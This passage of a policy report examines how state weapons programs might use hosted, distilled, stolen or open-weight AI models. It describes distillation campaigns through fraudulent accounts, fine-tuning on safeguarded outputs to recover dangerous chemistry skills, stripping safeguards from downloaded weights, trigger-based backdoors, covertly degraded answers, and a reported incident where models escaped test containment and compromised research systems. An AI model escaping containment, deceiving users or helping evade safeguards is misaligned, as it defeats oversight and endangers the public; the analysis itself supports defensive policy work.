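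No public ruling appears to settle whether Section 702 covers chatbots. According to ZwillGen, a law firm, companies have a better chance of avoiding the law if their service doesn't help users send or receive communications, and an AI company could argue that its users are only talking to a machine. Pfefferkorn's reasoning implies that chatbots are covered, because courts have long treated a visit to a website as a communication. In 2024, Congress also widened the law to cover what Goitein (2026), a critic of Section 702, called "a dizzying range" of American companies. A secret program has no way to find out whether the law applies, so a cautious one would have to assume that it does.

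Providers can also report users on their own initiative, as Anthropic has done with some of its findings. If the Stored Communications Act applies to AI companies, it limits what they may disclose voluntarily, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the company. OpenAI (2025) tells officials that it will disclose data without legal process only if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A program that is years from finishing a weapon might not meet that standard. Governments sometimes get customers' names in other ways. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the preview of a new model to a few partners and told the US government who they were, according to Bernama.

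A third country could steal the records instead. In 2024, American officials revealed that Chinese hackers had broken into US phone companies and reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. A similar break-in at an AI company could reveal what a program had asked and whether American agencies were watching the program. Resellers that store their customers' requests are probably easier targets.

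### The Swiss cipher company

Governments have lost secrets before by trusting a foreign supplier. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and rigged its machines to read customers' messages, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald. The two agencies had signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970.

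Crypto AG's customers had plenty of warning that its machines were rigged. *US and Germany secretly owned Swiss cryptography company* (De Maesschalck, 2020) quotes the investigation's list of lapses: incriminating letters that became public in the 1970s, careless remarks by President Reagan and other officials, and Iran's 1992 arrest of a company salesman who didn't know about the rigging. According to the CIA's internal history, Iran started buying from the company again almost immediately. When the full story came out, Schneier remarked in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that only the details were news.

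The Crypto AG case shows that a government can suspect a supplier and still keep using its product. But Crypto AG's customers thought the company came from a neutral country, while people who sign up for ChatGPT know it is American. A closer modern parallel is that Chinese AI companies secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude.

The Soviet Union and China were more careful and never bought Crypto AG's machines, but American and German spies still learned a great deal about both by reading other countries' messages. A weapons program that bans foreign AI services can be exposed in the same way by its suppliers and university partners, whose staff may paste its emails into a foreign chatbot to translate them.

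### What governments tell their own officials

China's secrecy law forbids connecting computers that hold state secrets to the internet, which rules out hosted models from any country for secret work. The Ministry of State Security has also warned people not to put secret material into AI tools. Chinese secrecy officials have publicised the case of a researcher who uploaded core data to an AI writing app to finish a report faster.

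Russian warnings are mostly about dependence on foreign technology. In 2023, President Putin called foreign dominance in AI unacceptable. The same year, Russia's security service accused Apple of helping American intelligence spy through iPhones, and several state bodies told their staff to stop using them for work. Iran's most drastic order came in June 2025, during its war with Israel. The country's cybersecurity command told officials and their bodyguards not to use devices connected to telecommunications networks, which would have cut off anyone who obeyed from every hosted model.

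American officials have given similar advice about Chinese services. In January 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek at work or in private.

Governments probably repeat these warnings because some people ignore them. The Chinese law enforcement user exposed a covert propaganda effort by having ChatGPT edit routine status reports. In 2025, according to press reports, the acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency uploaded documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. A tired engineer facing a deadline in a secret program could surely do the same.

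### Does secrecy rule out hosted models?

The damage from exposure depends on what a program has to hide. Nuclear laboratories in Russia and North Korea would mainly be protecting designs and test results, but a single convincing leak about a hidden biological program could lead to inspections, sanctions or an attack.

Suppose a hosted model would let a program finish six months sooner, and discovery would set it back ten years. Using the model then makes sense only if it adds less than about a 5% chance of discovery. The six months must also be the gain over the best model the program could run on its own machines, not over having no AI. Since open-weight models trail the frontier by some months to a year, the real gain may well be smaller. On these invented but fairly plausible numbers, a hosted model is unlikely to be worth the risk for core work.

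A hosted service can also disappear overnight, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June, or change without warning. A provider could secretly give a suspected user worse answers. No AI company appears to have admitted doing this to a state user, but Iran's engineers have good reason to worry because Iran lost centrifuges to Stuxnet, sabotage software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Bad answers would do much more harm in simulation code that nobody will check line by line than in a translation that someone will read anyway.

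The argument against hosted models is weaker as a prediction of what staff will do. The decision to use a chatbot is often made by a scientist, not by the manager who weighs six months against ten years. The scientist saves an afternoon, while the program bears nearly all the risk. Each request also looks harmless to scientists who see only their own. The temptation is stronger when the foreign model is much more capable. If it fixes in ten minutes a problem that the approved local model can't fix at all, some people will use it.

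Two of Anthropic's cases fit this pattern of partial caution. The toxin researcher described the substances only vaguely, and the air defence researcher also ran a model on an internal network. Neither is known to have worked for a biological, chemical or nuclear weapons program, but the cases suggest that people with something to hide sometimes show a foreign company only the parts of their work they think are safe to reveal.

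Secrecy therefore probably rules out hosted models for designs, test data and anything that reveals a program's purpose, at least where managers are competent. It is much less likely to rule out hosted models for the surrounding work. A state that wants the full benefit of a frontier model for its core work needs one it can run itself.

### Watching a suspect or closing the account

Most bans involve no hard choice. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and users appealed about 52,000 of the bans (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). With that many bans, the company has probably cut off some state users without learning who they were.

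A provider faces a harder choice once it suspects that a customer works for a weapons program. Closing the account stops the help, but the user can move to another service, or to an open-weight model where no provider can see the work. Leaving it open might reveal the program's institutes, suppliers and problems. Intelligence agencies often prefer to keep watching, and the owners of Crypto AG listened to its customers' messages for decades. But acting on what they learned could expose the source, as Reagan's remarks nearly did. Threat reports carry a similar risk, because they show future users how earlier ones were detected.

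But an AI company can't watch a weapons program without also helping it, because the company has to keep answering the program's questions. The CIA, by contrast, only had to sell cipher machines to Crypto AG's customers to read their messages. An American AI company would also need a licence to knowingly keep serving a weapons program, so the government should decide whether to keep watching. It can compare the account's activity with whatever else it knows.

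Instead of banning a user, a provider can keep the account open but block anything that would give real technical help. Safeguards had a similar effect in Anthropic's bird flu case, where the researcher got mostly clerical help while the company could still see the work. This seems better than an immediate ban if the user wants only paperwork and translation, provided it is done for a limited time and at a government's request. It is a bad idea if the user is getting past the safeguards, because the provider can't take back answers the model has already given.

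## Can a state copy or steal a model it cannot buy?

A state can copy part of a model that it can't buy, and Chinese companies have done this to American models on a large scale. Stealing the weights would be more useful, because the thief could run the whole model in private. No leading American laboratory appears to have confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights, but none appears to have claimed that it could stop a determined attempt by a top intelligence service.

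### What a distilled copy learns

In distillation, a developer trains its own model, the student, on a very large number of a stronger model's answers. Some developers also collect the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, or have that model grade the student's attempts and use the grades to train the student further. Distillation does not give the developer the stronger model's weights.

The student model mostly learns what the questions cover. Fifty thousand examples of repaired software would improve its programming a lot but teach it very little about medieval Korea.

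*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of training the same mid-sized open-weight model. DeepSeek trained one version by practice on problems and another by distillation, using about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its much larger model. On competition mathematics, the practice-trained version scored 47.0%, the distilled version 72.6% and R1 itself 79.8%. On difficult science questions, they scored 55.0%, 62.1% and 71.5% respectively. Distillation therefore beat practice by 26 points in mathematics but by only 7 in science.

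### The Chinese campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. They bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

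Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity the same month, and Google cited one attack that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026). He promised to share information with American developers and to "explore" ways of holding the distillers accountable.

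In September, three American security agencies named six companies in an advisory on distillation campaigns, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but they offered no direct evidence that it directed them, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

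*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. The company said it had not deliberately trained its underlying model on OpenAI's answers, though some had probably reached the model through ordinary web pages.

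The ministry is right that the technique is common. But its reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which are the main difference between these campaigns and what developers do with their own models.

### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The September advisory called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions against the companies, is more cautious. It argues that the campaigns' size and persistence show distillation is valuable, but that the public record doesn't show how central it is to any one company.

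A rough calculation supports some of this caution. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 130 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, over a hundred times as many. A company that distils another company's model still needs chips, engineers and a capable model of its own to start from.

Timing also limits what distillation can explain. The advisory says Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Those answers could have influenced only the last stages of training, because Kimi K3 came out less than two months after Fable 5, which was switched off for part of that time.

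DeepSeek's experiment shows that a small amount of good data can still matter a lot in those stages. Distillation probably explains a substantial part of the Chinese models' skill at programming and long tasks, but much less of their general knowledge. Even the April memo, as quoted by Asia Times, said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

### Measures against copying

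The companies' newest defences mostly protect the model's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 (Xu) on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Anthropic now makes the full reasoning harder to extract and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

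Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that these methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI reported that attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

Both companies tested their own defences, and distillers will adapt to them. The 71.8% score also suggests that a student model can learn a good deal without the full reasoning, and providers cannot hide the final answers because customers pay for them.

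Another defence, recommended in the September advisory, is to quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. Resellers mix distillation traffic with ordinary requests, so a scientist who buys access from a reseller might get the worse answers too.

Legal penalties have moved more slowly. In April, a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would publish a list of distillers and allow, but not require, sanctions against them. The bill does not appear to have become law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Even putting a developer on the list would not take back models it had already published.

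That limit matters most for weapons programs, which don't need to run a distillation campaign themselves. If a Chinese company distils an American model and publishes the result, any state can download it.

### Would weapons knowledge carry over?

When a model refuses a question, the distiller gets no useful answer, and the student model may learn to refuse too. Anthropic's account of the three campaigns lists programming, tool use, reasoning and data analysis among the targets, but not biology, chemistry or nuclear science. There is no published case of anyone distilling a frontier model for a weapons program.

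Those general skills are still useful to a weapons program because much of its work is coding, analysis and planning. The student model's own training data will also include plenty of scientific literature, and better reasoning could help it apply that material.

The best direct evidence concerns chemistry. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models on a safeguarded frontier model's answers to harmless questions. The trained models improved on dangerous chemistry tasks, closing about 40% of the gap with an unrestricted frontier model. The study graded written answers, which are weak evidence of whether anyone could carry them out in a laboratory. No comparable public test appears to exist for biological or nuclear weapons.

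Providers also block advanced hacking requests, so hacking offers a comparison with weapons work. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 and found it much weaker at hacking than its general scores implied. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Claude's filters had kept answers to such requests out of Kimi K3's training data.

This explanation is plausible, but the protection may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that, by September, a newer open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models, which, if true, means that the filters failed to block a lot of the relevant output.

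Biological capabilities may be harder to copy in this way. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a student model can learn by trial and error the skills that the stronger model's refusals kept out of its training data. Checking a biological design usually takes a laboratory and weeks of work, which is far too slow for this kind of training, even for a state program with its own laboratory.

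### Stealing the weights

A state that steals the weights avoids the problem of uneven copying, because the weights contain everything the model learned. The state also needs software to run the model, but could probably adapt published software if it knows the architecture.

A state that cannot buy a model needs only one copy of its weights. Meta and the French company Mistral have both had models leak and could not get them back. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

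A state that stole a model would need far less hardware to run it than the developer used to train it. Leading American companies don't publish the size of their models, but suppose one consists of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each. The file would be 1,000 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so one server could barely hold the model and two would run it comfortably. Serving a few dozen scientists would not take much more hardware than that. A larger model might need several servers.

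The file's size helps the defender. At one gigabit per second, sending out 1,000 gigabytes would take a little over two hours. If the laboratory limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, it would take 100 days, and someone would have many more chances to notice. But a limit on network traffic would not stop an employee with physical access to the drives from stealing the file.

### How well do laboratories guard them?

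In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels based on which attackers a laboratory could probably stop.

| RAND level | Attackers a laboratory could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
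| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The researchers meant SL5 to withstand an operation with roughly 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. They thought that no laboratory could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The laboratories' public commitments have been well below that. The stronger protections Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but explicitly did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended only SL2 for a model that could significantly help people with few resources build weapons of mass destruction. It isn't clear from public statements whether either company has since reached SL4.

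A presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed US military and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The RAND researchers thought reaching SL5 would require this kind of help, but the order doesn't show how secure the models are.

Known incidents at the laboratories have exposed less valuable things than weights:

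- In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that a hacker had broken into Mixpanel, its analytics supplier, and taken the names and email addresses of some developers. The hacker did not get passwords or conversations.
- In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies. The files described Google's chips and data centre software.
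- In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The release did not include the weights of the model behind it.
- In July 2026, OpenAI's own models got past the controls isolating them during a test and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

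The July incident is probably the most worrying of the four for weight security, even though no foreign state was behind it. Software with no inside help got through barriers that OpenAI had built to contain it, and a skilled intelligence service might find similar gaps.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so the laboratory might never notice, and a weapons program would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

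Chinese and Russian intelligence services could plausibly attempt such an operation. North Korea might too. The FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. A small country with a few dozen weapons scientists probably could not get a copy unless it recruited an insider or a larger state gave it one.

A stolen model also ages, so a state that wanted to stay ahead of open-weight models would have to steal again.

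## Are open-weight models good enough for a state program?

The best open-weight models are very probably already good enough for a state program to use for reading papers, translating, planning and writing ordinary code. They still trail the best hosted models, most clearly in hacking and large software projects. There is less evidence about the gap in biology and chemistry, because the main government measurements don't test weapons-related work in either subject.

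A weapons program needs a model that can do the task at hand, even if better models exist. Estimates that open-weight models are "six months behind" the frontier compare them with the best models, and are easy to misread as limits on what open-weight models can do.

### Why a constant lag keeps nothing out of reach

Suppose a single score measures a model's ability. The best hosted model gains 10 points every six months, and the best open-weight model is always six months behind. A program needs a model with a score of 50 for one of its tasks.

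| Date | Best hosted model | Best open-weight model | Which can do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 40 | 30 | Neither |
| July, year 1 | 50 | 40 | Only the hosted model |
| January, year 2 | 60 | 50 | Both |
| July, year 2 | 70 | 60 | Both |

The lag is the same in every row, but the open-weight model can do the task from January of the second year, and later progress at the frontier doesn't change that. Another task might require 60 or 90, but the lag would still only determine when open-weight models could do it.

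OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. By that December, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched it on a composite of several tests, scoring 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm. GPT-4o is now long out of date, but anyone with suitable hardware can privately run a model that does most of what it could. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new tasks possible.

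Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier matters more for tasks that keep getting harder. Defenders can use the newest models to find and fix weaknesses, so a model that could break into a network last year may fail this year. Enriching uranium doesn't get harder because someone else has a better model. A state whose models are six months behind is therefore at a lasting disadvantage in hacking, but in most laboratory science its position is closer to getting the same help six months later.

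### How large the gap is

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a method that can compare models even if they took different tests. The method gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit the results. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

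DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds half the time. The eight-month figure comes from comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, an earlier American model of about the same ability.

DeepSeek's own tests suggested a gap of only about two months. Estimates also differed for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on a public index, which put it only 3.4 months behind.

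*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of this difference probably arises because developers choose which results to publish and models may have seen public test questions during training. The private tests are the better guide for a program that wants help with unfamiliar problems.

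*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as frontier models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The gap was smaller on short tasks that test one skill than on long simulated attacks, where a model has to keep a plan going over many steps.

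In a joint British and American test the same month, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3 still finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

The newest figures for the lag are lower. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months on a general index from Epoch AI, a research group. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on 3 December by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the scores of the current open-weight leaders. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

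Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By Raschka's method, the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so the measured lag can depend as much on the date of measurement as on the model.

| Source and date | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
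| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 average | Best at each time | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 6 months |

These methods differ too much for the table to show a precise trend, but the gap has probably narrowed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. All the recent figures compare publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

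### What is known about biology and chemistry

None of the lags in the table is for weapons-related biology or chemistry. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its hacking results. CAISI's general evaluations include science questions, where the gap is much smaller than in software. On a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the best American model 83.0%. On a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

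On an easy test, a small gap in scores can mean a large relative difference in error rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 90% of one set of graduate-level science questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 96%, so DeepSeek V4 Pro was wrong two and a half times as often. That would matter to a laboratory that relied on thousands of answers.

The most direct comparison of open-weight and frontier models in biology is more than a year old. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on troubleshooting and practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

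Frontier models have since moved past that level. SecureBio, an American nonprofit that tests AI models in biology, reports that they now exceed its human-expert baselines. But its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. If frontier models' biology scores level off while open-weight models keep improving, the gap in biology will shrink, but one model isn't enough to show that this is happening.

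Scale AI, with advice from the US government, built a test of 600 chemistry questions, each of which could serve either legitimate research or harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about half correctly on average, and the best about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry improved from about 32% to about 48% with a model's help. Scale's summary doesn't separate open-weight models from hosted ones, so it doesn't show how far open-weight models lag.

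Developers of open-weight models often ask whether a new release would add to the risk from existing models, which is a narrower question than whether it is good enough for a weapons program. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared a new programming model with three existing open-weight models. The new model did no better on biology and chemistry tests, so Meta concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it doesn't show that the existing models are harmless, and each stronger release raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

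This evidence suggests that open-weight models are now good enough at biology to help trained staff with at least some of their work. OpenAI's o3 was already better than most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols in 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro now matches GPT-5, which is newer and generally stronger than o3. General ability doesn't guarantee the same result in virology, but it would be surprising if open-weight models were still far below o3 there.

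### What refusals are worth

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the same pattern in a wider comparison of 52 models. The most cautious models refused nearly all dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. These refusal rates matter much less for a state than for amateurs who use a model without modifying it, because a skilled user can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights.

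A hosted model may be three months ahead in general and still be less useful to a virologist if it refuses to answer. The researcher at bede.im whose question Claude Opus 5.5 refused had an expert molecular biologist grade other models' answers. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each earned 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5 earned 75%. The ranking means little because one expert graded answers to one ordinary question about clinical samples, but the refusal meant that Opus 5.5's lead over the open-weight models had no practical effect on that question.

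The lag therefore matters most on subjects that providers don't block, such as programming, mathematics and data analysis. These are also the subjects where a state program could most plausibly use a hosted model without attracting attention.

### Why tests on novices say little about state scientists

In 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The two groups' success rates did not differ significantly. Some observers concluded that practical skill is the real barrier, and others that the models were too weak.

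In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found support for the second explanation. The models often gave wrong advice, including several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They also did worse when questions were poorly written.

Both problems would affect experienced scientists differently from novices. A specialist asks clearer questions, notices more of the bad advice, and already has the practical skill that a novice lacks, but also has less to gain from basic instructions. A trial with novices could therefore show no benefit even if specialists would save months, or show a large benefit that specialists would hardly notice. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much a model helps experienced scientists.

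Zhang proposes describing a test's assumed user by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, facilities, money and time, so that the results are easier to interpret. A state program may be strong in all six, but even an established one has gaps, more likely in a neighbouring specialty than in basic laboratory technique. A useful test would give specialists from a program like this a problem just outside their own field and measure how many weeks the model saved.

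Meta's safety policy sets separate risk levels for low- and high-skilled users. However, its tests assumed a user who isn't an expert in developing language models, so they left out retraining, which a government can hire experts to do.

### What open biological design tools add

Biological design tools may matter more to a state than to a terrorist group, because a state is more likely to employ people who can use them. The lag between open and closed models is also less of an obstacle with these tools, because academic groups publish some of the best ones. In December 2025, the University of Washington released RFdiffusion3, an open-source program for designing proteins. NTI (2026), the American nonprofit formerly called the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that the program runs about ten times faster than its predecessor and does work that used to require several specialised models.

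A state program can run a frontier biological design tool on its own machines, with an open-weight language model to help operate it, so it does not need a hosted model for this work. Most computer-generated designs still fail in the laboratory, however.

### Running a model at home

The main advantage of an open-weight model is secrecy. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the American government's questions. A weapons program with its own hardware could go further and keep the model on a network with no outside connection. It would also avoid the risk of a provider suspending its account or changing the model without warning.

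Licences are a weak obstacle because a developer can't enforce them against users it can't monitor. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited military use.

The hardware is expensive for an individual but not for most governments. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. At one byte each, they would fit on three or four servers with eight H200 chips each. Four such servers might cost one to two million dollars, which is trivial for a nuclear weapons program but could be a large part of the budget for a few dozen scientists in a poor country. Export controls may also make the chips hard to buy.

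A smaller or older model would need less hardware. Judging by what developers charge, computing time is also cheap once the hardware is in place. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

No provider will help if something goes wrong. Small set-up errors can make a model worse without obvious signs, and CAISI checked for them by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt recommended by Z.ai. A secret program can't easily send the model's developer a detailed question about why the model performs badly on its real work, so it needs engineers with security clearance who can find such problems themselves.

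A foreign developer may also have planted flaws in a model's weights. Nobody can tell from three trillion numbers how a model will behave in every situation, and researchers have trained models to act normally until a particular word or subject comes up. A program's staff would have to worry that a foreign intelligence service had done the same. Running the model on an isolated network keeps it from sending data out but doesn't prevent it from giving wrong answers.

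There is no public evidence that a major open-weight model sabotages weapons work, but at least one has shown political bias. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked political questions in Chinese, but 7% in English. A user who tested it only in English would have missed most of the bias. The US government has told CAISI to assess potential security vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

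For most programs, the risk of a hidden flaw is probably a reason to check important results rather than to avoid open weights. Programs can compare answers from models made in different countries, which are unlikely to share sabotage, and test the models on problems they have already solved. These checks work better for code and calculations than for advice about an experiment nobody has tried.

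### Will the supply last?

Open-weight models stay close to the frontier because companies keep releasing new ones. The companies could stop, or release models without the most dangerous abilities.

Moonshot tried the second approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training but kept its general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

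The removal had a modest effect. On Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, the published model solved 81% of the tasks, against 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). General improvements therefore added far more hacking ability than the removal took away, probably because much of hacking is skilled programming. Moonshot also reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, so anyone who wanted a model that was better at hacking could download a competitor's.

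Moonshot cut material on hacking, and the result may not carry over to biology. Leaving out detailed material on dangerous viruses might work better, because experimental facts are harder for a model to work out by reasoning than a working program is. The omission would also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in specialised biological models despite filtering. A state program may also have the missing data in its own archives. Removing dangerous material therefore seems more likely to hinder a novice, or a small program with few records, than an established laboratory.

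Some companies may stop publishing their best models, because a company that spends heavily on a model has an obvious reason to charge for it. Alibaba, which has published many earlier Qwen models, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported. So far, though, other companies have supplied alternatives. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, so the supply of open-weight models doesn't depend on China alone.

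The Chinese government could also restrict releases. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, but it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. American export law similarly excludes published information.

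The exemption protects models that are already online, which no government could recall anyway, but its effect on new models is less clear. If a model counts as public only after its release, the developer might need a licence to publish it, even if the process is simple. Chinese officials could then hold back an unusually capable model without banning open-weight releases in general. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, which suggests it doesn't plan to do this often.

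Even a complete halt to new open-weight releases would leave a program with every model it had already downloaded. A copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro will be as good at translation, code or chemistry in 2030 as it is now, and better software around it may make it more useful. A halt would mainly withhold abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. How long that would delay a state depends on whether it can get those abilities some other way.

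## How can a state make its own AI companies help?

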